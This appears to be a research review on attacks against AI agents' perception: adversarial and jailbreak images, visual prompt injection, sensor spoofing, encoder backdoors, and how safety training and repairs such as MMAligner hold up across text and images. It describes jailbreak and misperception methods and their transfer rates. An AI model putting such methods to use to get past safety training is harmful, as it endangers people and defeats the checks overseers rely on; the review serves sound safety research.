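# Attacks on the perception of aligned AI agents: encoders, sensors and physical scenes

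## What is an agent's perception front end, and what does safety training act on?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools or machinery, so its output can click a button, make a payment or turn a wheel. Many agents also take in pictures, sound or distance measurements. Developers give the model *safety training*, which makes it refuse harmful requests and follow set rules of conduct. Security researchers have shown that an attacker can falsify what the agent sees or hears without changing those rules. Published attacks alter images, place written text in a scene, tamper with a component before use, feed false signals to a sensor or use printed patterns that cause errors.

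How much this helps an attacker depends on how the agent is built. The *perception front end* is everything between the world and the *language core*: the sensors, the signal processing, and the encoder and projector, which are software that turns an image into something a language model can read. The language core is the language model, which reads the front end's output together with text and decides what to say or do.

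A warehouse robot makes a convenient example. It has one firm rule: it must never move while a person is in its path.

### One camera frame, from the aisle to the wheels

The physical scene, *w*, is a worker stepping into the aisle. The camera, *S*, turns the light from *w* into a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. Preprocessing, *N*, rescales that grid to the input size of the next stage. The *encoder*, *E*, is a neural network that works on small square patches of the image and produces vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the image's content. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) trained models that split an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches and produced one vector for each.

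The *projector*, *P*, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format in which the language core, *L*, holds words. A text embedding, *T*, does the same for the written instruction *ℓ*, here the day's task plus the rule about people. The core reads both sets of vectors in one sequence, and an action decoder, *D*, turns its result into a motor command *a*:

a = D( L( P(E(N(S(w)))), T(ℓ) ) )

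*General Hazard Detection* (2026), which describes a system that checks images against written safety rules, splits the middle of the chain into nearly the same functions. The four innermost steps make up the front end, which we can write as a single function, F(w) = P(E(N(S(w)))). The whole agent is then a = D(L(F(w), T(ℓ))).

A working robot goes through this chain again and again. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robot models, writes the result as a policy, π(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ, ℓ), which gives the probability of action aₜ at time t, given every observation so far and the instruction ℓ. An observation includes camera images and, in some robots, readings from the joints. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) adds past actions and a description of the robot's body to the policy's inputs. Each action changes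 the next frame, which creates a feedback loop. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that small perception errors can grow in this loop, partly because the stages rarely pass on how uncertain their outputs are. For example, the warehouse robot's core may receive vectors that represent an empty aisle, with no indication of how uncertain they are.

### Why a rule reaches no further than the representation

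The rule "stop if *w* contains a person in the path" is about the world, *w*, but the language core receives only the front end's output, F(w). Safety training can therefore only teach it a rule of the form "stop if F(w) indicates a person in the path".

Let w₀ be the empty aisle and w₁ the same aisle with the worker in it. Suppose an attack makes F(w₁) equal to F(w₀). The core then gets the same input in both cases and behaves identically, whatever the weights of *L* and *D*. Further training on the core cannot fix this, because training that made the robot halt on that input would also make it halt in front of every empty aisle of that kind. Since the worker is missing from its perception, the robot moves, and its representation of the scene shows no violation of the rule.

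*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) uses exact equality, the extreme case, as an upper limit on what such attacks can achieve. A real attack only has to push F(w₁) into the region that the core treats as empty. Some trace of the worker may survive there, and a better-trained core could in principle detect it. *F* also covers every sensor the robot has, so an earlier frame or a laser scan may still register the worker after the attack has corrupted the camera image.

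A model can also perceive a scene correctly and still make the wrong decision. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) separated errors of perception from errors of judgment. They built 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light changed to red, and used the same request with both images. Three openly available models judged whether each combination of image and request was safe, and also answered a question about the edit ("Is the traffic light red?"). The models judged an unsafe combination safe in 78 cases. In 61 of those, they answered the question about the edit correctly, so they had registered the hazard but misjudged it.

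The same experiment traced the safety judgement through the language model by copying internal states from the safe run into the unsafe one, layer by layer. The judgement appeared first in the vectors for the edited region, then in the text that follows the image, and finally in the last position before the answer. Strengthening the link from image to text, a repair inside the core, recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards. None of these images had been attacked, so for unattacked input much of the problem is in the part that safety training can reach. The experiment did not measure how often falsified input removes the hazard from the representation altogether.

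### Which weights safety training changes

Training compares a model's output with the output its developers want and sends a correction, the gradient, back through the network to adjust its weights. Developers often freeze the encoder, which means that training doesn't change its weights. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the simplest design, in which features flow from the encoder through a thin projector and no gradient flows back to the encoder.

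In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to abandon a forbidden task halfway through. They used demonstrations of the task, keeping the camera images but replacing the recorded actions with "hold still". In simulation, when the policy took over midway, the original version finished the forbidden task 99.7% of the time and the retrained version 1.3%. The training updated the language-model layers and the action head. It works well when the robot sees properly, but the learned halt depends on the encoder representing the scene in a way that lets the core recognise the forbidden task.

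*EMBGuard* (2026) trains a separate guard model to warn robots of physical hazards, also with the encoder frozen. In preliminary trials, training the encoder as well still gave effective risk detection but made the guard worse at explaining the hazard. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) likewise fine-tunes only the language model of a robot agent, though to improve skill rather than safety.

Some training does change the encoder. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) left its encoder unfrozen throughout training to improve the model's grasp of Korean material. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning after the main training, which rewards good answers, makes a model's visual representations stronger and more localised. The evidence comes from tests such as image classification and segmentation, which don't measure resistance to attack, and rewarding good answers about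 ordinary pictures does little to encourage that resistance.

### Bolted-on encoders, native models and robot policies

A *vision-language model* is a language model with an image encoder attached or trained in. The attached kind came first. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes LLaVA, an early open model that joined a frozen encoder called CLIP to an existing language model and initially trained only the projector between them. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that this approach still works at large scale, with a 50-million-parameter projector connecting a 400-million-parameter encoder to a frozen 743-billion-parameter language model. Everything the language model receives from an image passes through the projector, which is about one fifteen-thousandth of the model's size.

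Developers train a *natively multimodal* model on images and text together from the start. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines the strict version as a single model, trained from scratch, that uses the same parameters for both. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) says the field has been moving this way and lists Gemini and Llama 4 among the models that introduce vision early.

A model described as "natively multimodal" can still have a frozen encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) applies the term to the whole Gemma 4 family, and all but one of the models have frozen encoders. The 31-billion-parameter version reads images through a frozen encoder of 550 million parameters. The exception is the 12-billion-parameter version, which has no encoder and uses a single matrix of 35 million parameters to pass image patches directly to the language model.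 For a security assessment, it is useful to know which weights changed in training, and this can't be determined from the word "native".

Brown and colleagues draw the line more cleanly, at the *fusion boundary*, which is the first layer where image and text vectors can interact. Most visual processing happens before this boundary if the model has a separate encoder, but inside the language model if it doesn't. In the second case, the front end consists only of the sensor and a simple conversion, and the safety gradient can reach the layers that recognise a person, although later layers still depend on the output of earlier ones.

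In controlled comparisons, Brown and colleagues found that a model without an encoder did worse on visual questions than one with an encoder, even after they enlarged it by the encoder's parameter count. A model with vision-only modules inside its first layers did about as well as one with a separate encoder, so future models may well process images inside the core. The study measured question answering and language skill, so whether this change would make models harder to deceive remains open. Joint training has not by itself made refusal depend on images. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that refusal depended mainly on the text of the request in six models with grafted encoders and four native ones.

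A *vision-language-action model* is a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) lists three ways to produce these movements. The model can write them as text-like tokens, pass its features to a smaller "action expert" network that generates smooth motion, or process images, words and actions as one sequence in one network. The basic training teaches the model to copy human demonstrations by raising the probability of the action the demonstrator took. The model learns a rule such as the warehouse robot's only if the demonstrations reflect it or someone adds training like Liu and colleagues'.

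These robot models inherit all of the front end's weaknesses. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, in which the action expert gets its observation only through the vectors that the vision-language model produces. Li and colleagues add that developers usually freeze the encoder or tune it only lightly during robot training, and they identify the encoder as the main entry point for altered images.

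### Where an attacker can step in, and what can follow

An attacker can intervene at three places in the chain. The first is the scene, *w*, where someone can put up a sign, move an object or attach an *adversarial patch*, a printed or displayed pattern optimised to cause errors in a model that processes it. Ma and colleagues point out that such attacks get past digital defences because the camera and software work exactly as designed. The second is the sensor, *S*. *Sensor spoofing* feeds it a false physical signal, such as light, sound or radio. The third is the encoder's weights, where a supplier or intruder can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger later switches on. An agent that reads web pages or uploads has no camera, so the attacker supplies the image file directly.

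Any of these can lead to one of three outcomes, and they call for different remedies.

| Outcome | What the language core represents | What the warehouse robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: the input makes the model do what its safety training should make it refuse | A person in the path | Drives on and breaks its rule |
| Misperception: the input makes the model see something false, on which it acts within its rules | An empty aisle | Drives on, as its rule allows |
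| Visual prompt injection: the model obeys text in the scene as an instruction | The scene, including the text | Carries out an order from someone with no authority to give it |

Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that jailbreaks and prompt injections induce misaligned behaviour, while a misperception leaves the model's alignment intact, and they conclude that refusal training is irrelevant to misperception. When misperception is the only fault, that conclusion follows from the argument about F(w₁) and F(w₀). Real cases can be harder to classify, because a robot that drives at a worker looks the same from outside whichever failure caused it. The plain question that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues asked their models would help distinguish the two failures, because a model that reports a person in the aisle and drives anyway has a different fault from one that reports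 no person.

### How studies describe and count attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to cause a model to make a mistake. For images, researchers usually write it as x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the change, and limit the change with a *perturbation budget*. A common budget is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each may shift up or down by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. People have trouble noticing changes this small. A patch may instead change its own area completely, but must leave the rest of the picture alone.

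Attackers also differ in what they know. With *white-box* access, they can inspect the model's weights and compute which change will do the most damage. With *black-box* access, they can only submit inputs and observe outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats the two separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Attacks can also *transfer*, meaning that an attack built on one model works against another that the attacker could not inspect, which narrows the gap between white-box and black-box access. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to public encoders but cannot inspect the inner workings of the targeted commercial models. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and testing a defence only against non-adaptive attacks is not a hard test.

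Researchers usually measure attacks by their *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The definition of that goal is specific to each study, so two rates of 80% may describe very different things. Harm can also occur even when the rate is low. Liu and colleagues tested several repairs on a robot policy with a planted backdoor. Before repair, the policy reached the attacker's target in 87.5% of episodes. One repair reduced this to zero, but the robot still caused a physical incident, such as dropping what it held, in 22.5% of episodes.

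## Does safety training done in text hold for images?

Developers do most safety training with written requests, partly because harmful examples that combine text and images are much harder to collect. Models often refuse a harmful request in words but comply when part of the same request arrives as an image. This difference, called the *cross-modality safety gap*, concerns jailbreaks rather than misperception. It occurs even though the language core reads text and images together, so a model could in principle apply what it learned from text to images.

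### The same request in two forms

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, measured the gap with 972 pairs of requests from MM-SafetyBench, a public test set that contains each request once as text and once as text with an image. Their results for the harmful requests were:

| Model | Refused, text only | Refused, image plus text | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 |
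| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 |

These falls are in percentage points, although the paper writes them with a percent sign. The four open models' refusal rates fell by 31.6 points on average, which means they lost more than half of their refusals. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each lost a little under a third of theirs.

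A model might comply more often with the image version simply because that version is vaguer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash whether the two forms of each request had the same intent. The judges agreed that they did for 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs. However, the judges may not have seen the images, because the printed instructions describe their input as "the text part" of the image version. In a second check, when the four open models did not refuse, an average of 92% of their answers dealt with the original harmful request at least in part, so the models had mostly understood the request in the image version.

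The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. In a later experiment on a subset of the same requests, the study reports different starting refusal rates for the same models, without explanation. LLaVA, for example, refuses 25.4% of image requests in that experiment, compared with 0.6% earlier. Using the later image rates and the original text rates, the average gap in the open models would be about 19 points.

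In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B harmful written questions together with harmless pictures that the questions did not depend on. The model answered unsafely 61.5% of the time, compared with 1.9% without a picture. Even a blank image produced unsafe answers 56.9% of the time. Since the images added nothing harmful, their presence alone must have disrupted the model's refusals.

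Newer models mostly keep refusing harmful requests when a blank image is added. Li and colleagues, in the study of safety neurons mentioned earlier, gave ten open models 472 harmful requests. When the harm was in the words, adding a blank image changed the refusal rate by less than two percentage points in six of the models and by at most ten in the others. The test favours the models somewhat, because they kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models had refused as plain text.

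The gap returns when the wording is neutral and only the picture is harmful. Refusal rates for these requests ranged from 10% in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93% in Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which both studies tested, refused 91% of the requests in plain text and 62% when only the picture was harmful, a drop similar to the one Zhang and colleagues found. Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate fell by only five points. Some of these drops may occur because a picture of a scene can be less explicit than a written request.

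### Is the refusal mechanism intact for images?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in the language core of the four open models. Each layer turns an input into vectors, and they used the vector at the last position before the answer. They subtracted the average vector for harmless text from the average for harmful text that the model refused, which gave a direction, *d*. The further an input lies along *d*, the more likely the model is to refuse it.

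They then measured how far is far enough. They took 20 harmless inputs and pushed their vectors along *d* until the model began to refuse. The median push is the *refusal boundary*, τ. For an image request *x* with vector e(x), its position relative to the boundary is

δ(x) = (e(x) − μ) · d − τ

where μ is the average vector of harmless image requests. The model tends to refuse when δ(x) is positive. The direction comes from text alone, but the researchers estimated τ separately for text and for images, because the two kinds of input start from different places.

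Pushing harmless image requests along *d* by the amount τ made the four models refuse 68% to 92% of them. Pushing equally far in the opposite direction, or at right angles to *d*, gave refusal rates of only 0% to 18%, so the refusals came from this particular direction and not from general disruption of the model. *d* also separates text from images, as expected from the gap. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text requests lay beyond the boundary, compared with 43% of harmful image requests. In LLaVA, the shares were 32% and zero.

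The paper concludes that the refusal mechanism is intact but that harmful images don't activate it. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) supports the first claim, reporting that refusal directions extracted from text alone also work on multimodal inputs in several models. It also reports that some components specific to one kind of input can point along the refusal direction whether or not the content is safe, so pushing every image towards refusal would block harmless ones.

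### Is there a separate mechanism for harmful images?

Li and colleagues studied single neurons, each of which is one number inside a layer. They first looked for neurons whose activity distinguished refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. They then replaced each candidate's activity with its average on harmless requests and checked whether the model became less likely to refuse, using 300 control neurons for comparison. Because other neurons can compensate when one is switched off, they repeated the search twice with the confirmed neurons switched off.

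For text, the search found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model, 88 on average, which is less than 0.01% of the total. Switching them off lowered the refusal rate for openly harmful requests by an average of 43 percentage points. The drop ranged from 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B. In some models, including Qwen3.5-9B, the neurons seem to control the stock phrases of a refusal more than the decision to refuse.

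The same search with harmful images and a neutral request found between zero and nine neurons per model, even though it covered more types of component. Switching these neurons off reduced refusals on images like those used to find them, but had no consistent effect on a new set of images. The neurons probably respond to features of the first image collection rather than to harm in general.

The contrast held in the four natively multimodal models too, which had 51 to 130 text safety neurons and at most nine visual ones. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused under 6% of the images used in the search, so there was little refusal behavior to locate. Gemma-4-31B is the most striking case, because it refused more than 90% of them and the search still found no visual safety neurons. But its encoder is frozen, so this result isn't evidence about what happens when safety training reaches the layers that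 process images.

The paper's claim that text safety occupies about 5 directions and visual safety at least 50 comes from a second analysis. The researchers removed whole directions from the model's vectors, starting with those that best separate harmful from harmless inputs, and measured how far refusals fell. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing 5 text directions cut refusals by 5 points, and removing 100 cut them by 7. For images, removing 5 directions cut refusals by 33 points, and removing 50 cut them by 53.

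This evidence is weaker than the neuron counts. The visual half covers only four models, all from the Qwen family and all with an added encoder, so it doesn't test natively multimodal models. Removing random directions also lowers refusals, and only one model has that control. In that model, removing 5 directions lowered refusals on visual inputs by 22 points more than removing random ones did, and removing 50 lowered them by 28 points more, so 5 directions were enough to produce most of the effect. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the complexity of visual safety from the complexity of images in general. They use "diffuse" to mean that visual safety is spread over many parts of the model, and don't claim that it is absent.

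### Where the two studies part

Switching off the text neurons also reduced refusals when only the picture was harmful, by 20 percentage points on average and from 89% to 63% in Gemma-4-31B. Refusals of images therefore depend partly on the mechanism for refusing text, as Zhang and colleagues would expect, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

It is still unclear what happens earlier, when the model has to recognise that an image calls for a refusal. On the first account, the model already has a usable boundary for refusal, but the vectors for harmful images fall on the wrong side of it. On the second, the model has a compact trigger for refusing text but no comparable one for images. Li and colleagues conclude that developers will probably have to train on visual representations directly rather than rely on the text mechanism to cover them.

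The pushing experiment can't establish which of these accounts is right. It shows that the model refuses once a vector crosses the boundary, but the researchers moved the vectors themselves and used harmless images. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the model can detect harm in an image.

Some evidence suggests that the detector partly works. The open models mostly understood the harmful image requests they answered, and Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that models could often identify a hazard that they had just judged safe. But a model can understand a request without classing it as one to refuse. The most plausible reading of both studies is that text and images share the last stage of refusal, but the signal that reaches it from harmful images is weak and scattered. The range from 10% to 93% suggests that the signal's strength varies by model.

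### Training on text alone

If the last stage is shared, more safety training in text should help with images. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, found that it did. They used *unlearning*, which trains a model away from particular outputs. Their version made harmful answers less likely and refusals of the same requests more likely, and it penalised any change in how the model answered ordinary questions. They trained only on text, updating the language core of two LLaVA models and freezing the encoder and projector.

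The researchers then tested the models on two sets of attacks that combine images and text. In LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate fell from 76% to 8% on one set and from 38% to 2% on the other. In LLaVA-1.6, it fell from 55% to 2% and from 41% to 2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images hardly changed. Training took a little over two hours, about a sixth as long as training with images.

The paper's comparison doesn't establish its suggestion that training with images brings no added benefit. Unlearning with images did worse than unlearning with text, but it used a small, narrow set of attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on a more varied set of images did nearly as well as text unlearning on most measures. The range of harms in the training data seems to have mattered more than whether the data included images.

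Unlearning also acts on a model's output. It makes the model less likely to write harmful text, whatever the input, without requiring it to recognise a harmful image. This fits the idea of a shared last stage. The result is less reassuring for robots, whose safety training has to prevent harmful movements rather than harmful text. The two models were also small and are now old, and the attacks were not adaptive.

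### Images are not always the easier route

Results for stronger models are mixed. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful tasks. It disguised the requests in four visual formats and compared each with a similar disguise in text. Three language models judged the answers, and an attack counted as a success if any of five attempts produced a full, usable answer.

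In one format, image attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 for 40.9% of requests and text attacks for 10.7%. With a single attempt, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%. In the same format, the difference was much smaller for GPT-5.2 (8.2% versus 5.7%) and almost zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the larger Qwen3-VL model.

In another format, text attacks succeeded more often than image attacks against all five models tested with both. The success rates against Claude Haiku 4.5 were 39.6% with text and 13.8% with images, and against GPT-5.2 they were 24.5% and 13.2%. In the two remaining formats, whether text or images worked better depended on the model. In one of them, images succeeded more than twice as often as text against Gemini 3.1 Pro, while text did slightly better against Gemini 3 Flash.

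Lower attack success with images did not generally mean better safety. In the format where text attacks always did better, the main change was that models misunderstood the images. Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood 25% of the text versions and 60% of the image versions, and it refused a smaller share of all attempts with images. Even in the format where image attacks did well, its refusals fell from 95% of attempts with text to 46% with images, and misunderstandings made up most of the difference. Misunderstandings also count as failed attacks, so much of that fall doesn't show up in the attack success rate. Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may become more effective as models get better at interpreting images, unless refusal improves too.

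These results show that images don't always get past safety training more easily than text. But a model that refuses a disguised request in text may still comply when the request is an image. These disguises all carry meaning that the model has to work out, unlike jailbreak images that an attacker optimises pixel by pixel.

### Moving harmful images across the boundary

Zhang and colleagues based a fix on their diagnosis, also called MMAligner. It fine-tunes the model so that harmful image requests fall just inside the existing refusal boundary, using the quantity δ(x) from above. One part of the training objective penalises negative values of δ(x) for harmful requests. A second penalises values far above zero, because large shifts damage the model's other abilities. A third keeps the vectors for harmless images close to where they were before fine-tuning.

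After training on 200 pairs of requests, the four open models refused 99.8% of the remaining harmful image requests from MM-SafetyBench, up from 38%. On VLGuard, a test set not used in training, refusals rose from 36% to almost 100%. They reached 98.5% on a set of published jailbreaks. Scores on two general tests of image understanding fell by less than two points. Removing the first of the two penalties on harmful requests eliminated most of the safety gain, and removing the second reduced general ability.

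The researchers also tried training only the projector, which raised refusals on MM-SafetyBench to 71% but lowered the score on one of the general tests by about ten points. Training can therefore close part of the gap without changing the core, though this works less well than training the core.

The repair's success supports the "intact mechanism" account less strongly than the paper suggests. The training examples include labelled harmful and harmless images, so the model may be learning which images to refuse as well as recovering an ability it already had. Results on less familiar material suggest such learning. On SaLAD, a set of everyday safety situations, refusals rose from 24% to 75%, but the model still failed to refuse in a quarter of the cases.

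The judge behind the 99% figure was instructed to count a reply as a refusal if it only describes the image or gives generic information. In the paper's examples, the repaired LLaVA-NeXT responds to harmful requests by describing the picture. These replies are safe enough, but they aren't evidence that the model recognised the harm.

Fewer refusals do not translate directly into more harm, either. The unrepaired models refused only 36% of the requests in VLGuard, but Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, rated 97% of their answers harmless. It may have missed some harmful answers. Repairing the models raised the refusal rate on that test to nearly 100%, but the gain in safety measured by the classifier was much smaller.

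A model can also refuse most harmful requests by refusing too many requests in general. One rival method in the comparison refused almost every harmful request but also many harmless ones, while MMAligner kept refusals of harmless requests below 4%. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports that existing safety training can also substantially increase multimodal reasoning models' refusals of borderline requests.

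Further fine-tuning can weaken the repair. After 1,000 ordinary examples, refusals on MM-SafetyBench fell to 83%, though with two rival methods they fell below 45%. Adaptive attacks that altered only the image produced harmful answers in at most 5% of cases. Attacks that changed the model's internal vectors while it ran succeeded in up to 30%. The image attack was brief, and every result in this test is a multiple of 5%, which would fit about 20 prompts per model. A longer attack on a larger sample could give a different result.

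MMAligner needs access to a model's weights, so the customers of a closed model can't apply it themselves. It also covers only harms that someone could express in text. If the core never learned to refuse something in words, it has no refusal boundary for the image to cross.

### Filtering the answer

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and check its answers. A harmful answer is text even when the request was an image, so a filter trained on text can inspect it. Azulay and colleagues tested a small filter, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, on answers to requests disguised in one of their four formats. It flagged most of the answers that complied and few of the refusals.

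Zhang and colleagues tested older systems of this kind on MM-SafetyBench, with mixed results. MLLM-Protector, which detects harmful answers and rewrites them, raised the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmless from 77% to 98%, but added almost nine seconds per request. ECSO, which has the model check its own answer and replace the image with a caption if it finds a problem, scored worse than no defence on three of the four models.

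Such filters look for harmful content in the answer. If the warehouse robot's model misses a worker and reports that the aisle is clear, that report contains nothing harmful for them to detect.

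## What can a subtly altered image do to an aligned model?

An attacker can make small changes to an image's pixels to try to jailbreak a model or make it misperceive what the image shows. Both kinds of image can look harmless to a person. Jailbreak images have mostly failed on models other than the ones used to make them, but misperception images regularly work on commercial models whose weights the attacker has never seen.

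### Jailbreak images for open models

Researchers made the first jailbreak images for aligned models in 2023. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) reported in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that the automated text attacks of the time were too weak to break aligned language models reliably, but that altered images could make multimodal models misbehave in almost any way the attacker chose.

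An attacker who has a model's weights can leave them unchanged and use the gradient to adjust the image until the output they want becomes likely. Pixel values can change in tiny steps, and the gradient gives the direction to move each one. The search is much harder with text because the attacker can only swap whole words.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, optimised one image to make a model more likely to output 66 derogatory sentences. They showed the image to MiniGPT-4, an early open model, with 40 harmful instructions and checked ten answers to each by hand. With a change of at most 16/255 per colour value, harmful answers rose from 26% to 62% for attacks on identity groups, from 49% to 59% for disinformation and from 50% to 80% for violence and crime. None of the 66 sentences dealt with crime, so the image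 had weakened refusals in general. MiniGPT-4 already complied with many of these requests when shown an ordinary image, which made it an easy target.

An attacker may not need access to the language model. In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) used only the vision encoder to make harmless-looking images that got past safety training done in text.

Early evidence that such images transfer between models was weak. Qi and colleagues tested images made on one model against two others, but they measured toxic text, which is a weaker test than compliance with harmful requests. On a LLaVA model built on Llama 2, the share of toxic outputs rose from 9% to 18% or 21%, depending on which model the image was made on. An image made on LLaVA itself raised it to 52%. These figures are for the strongest of four versions of each image.

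### Why the images rarely work on other models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open models. The models varied in their encoder, language model, training data and whether they had safety training. Each image jailbroke the model it targeted, and safety training made no noticeable difference to how long this took. The images had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model.

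In other fields, attacks optimised against several models at once often transfer better to new models, so the researchers optimised each image against a group of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it.

In the paper's tests, images transferred only between near-copies of a model. Four models started from identical weights and were then trained on overlapping data. An image made for one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it targeted. Further training of a single model also weakened the effect. An image made after the first pass through the training data scored about 40% after the third, against a baseline of 30%. Attacks on eight near-copies together transferred strongly to most of the remaining ones. The paper says it doesn't rule out transferable jailbreak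 images.

It offers two explanations. The first is that images give attackers too much freedom. A text attack of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. With that many options, the search can find an image that exploits accidental quirks of all eight models, which would explain why eight took no longer to break than one.

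The other explanation is the projector. Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model, and others train both together from the start. Images made for a model trained jointly from the start failed on an otherwise identical model whose projector was first trained alone, even when the attack used eight near-copies. How visual vectors enter the language core therefore seems to matter a great deal.

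Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, turned the second explanation into a small theorem. Suppose a model computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x and w converts that vector into an output. Another model computes exactly the same function, but with its internal vectors rotated by a matrix Q:

φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w′ = Qᵀw

If an attacker changes the input x, both outputs change equally, because the two functions are the same. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the internal vector, the original model's output changes by w · δ and the rotated model's by w · Qδ. When δ is chosen to do the most damage to the original model, the share of that damage that carries over to the rotated model averages zero for a random rotation in H dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1/√H. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for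 a language model of 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation is about 1.6%.

Gupta and colleagues apply this to images by treating words as the input that all language models share and pictures as changes to the internal vectors, which each projector arranges differently. Their experiments support the idea. Jailbreak text made on two vision-language models had success rates ranging from 0% to 100% on 14 others. No two of the models they compared had similar vectors for the same pictures after the projector. The jailbreaks did transfer when they bypassed the projector and optimised the vectors directly at that point.

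The theorem fits less well than the experiments. An attacker who alters pixels changes the input, so the attack should transfer if the two models compute the same function. But the match can only be approximate, and it holds mainly for ordinary pictures. A jailbreak image pushes the core into a state that ordinary pictures don't produce, and there is no reason to expect the models to match there. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and that they tested only models with attached encoders.

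### Better transfer since 2024

Later work has had more success in making images that also work on other models. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, report that an image optimised on several models also worked on architectures not used to make it. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, made an image on one open model and tested it on five others. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average attack success rate was 52%, compared with 6% without an attack.

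The image doesn't deserve all the credit, because the attack also wraps each request in a fixed form of words. For four of the five models, the paper reports what happens when the image is missing:

| Model | No attack | Attack wording only | Wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

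On LLaVA-1.6, the wording accounted for nearly all of the effect. The image made a large difference on the other three models, so a jailbreak image can transfer between unrelated open models.

The effect on commercial models was much smaller. Across GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the average rose from 20% without an attack to 32% with one. All three were small models even when new, and Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of this test. The comparison also has no wording-only condition, so it can't show how much of the 12-point rise came from the image.

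For now, jailbreak images mainly threaten people who run open models, because anyone can download a model's weights and attack it directly. In the published tests, these images transfer to commercial models, but only weakly.

### Why misperception transfers better

Making a model misperceive an image is a simpler task. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and colleagues altered pictures so that several public encoders gave them vectors close to those of a different picture or a phrase. They then submitted the altered pictures to commercial models. They used methods about ten years old to show how little skill an attacker needs.

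The paper first attributes the good transfer to low-level visual features that many encoders share, and later to shared concepts. One experiment favours the second explanation. The researchers started from random noise and altered it to match a phrase about a celebrity smoking. A figure resembling that person became faintly visible, along with fragments of the words. When they gave Grok 4.2 this image as the basis for a new one, it produced a realistic picture of the celebrity smoking.

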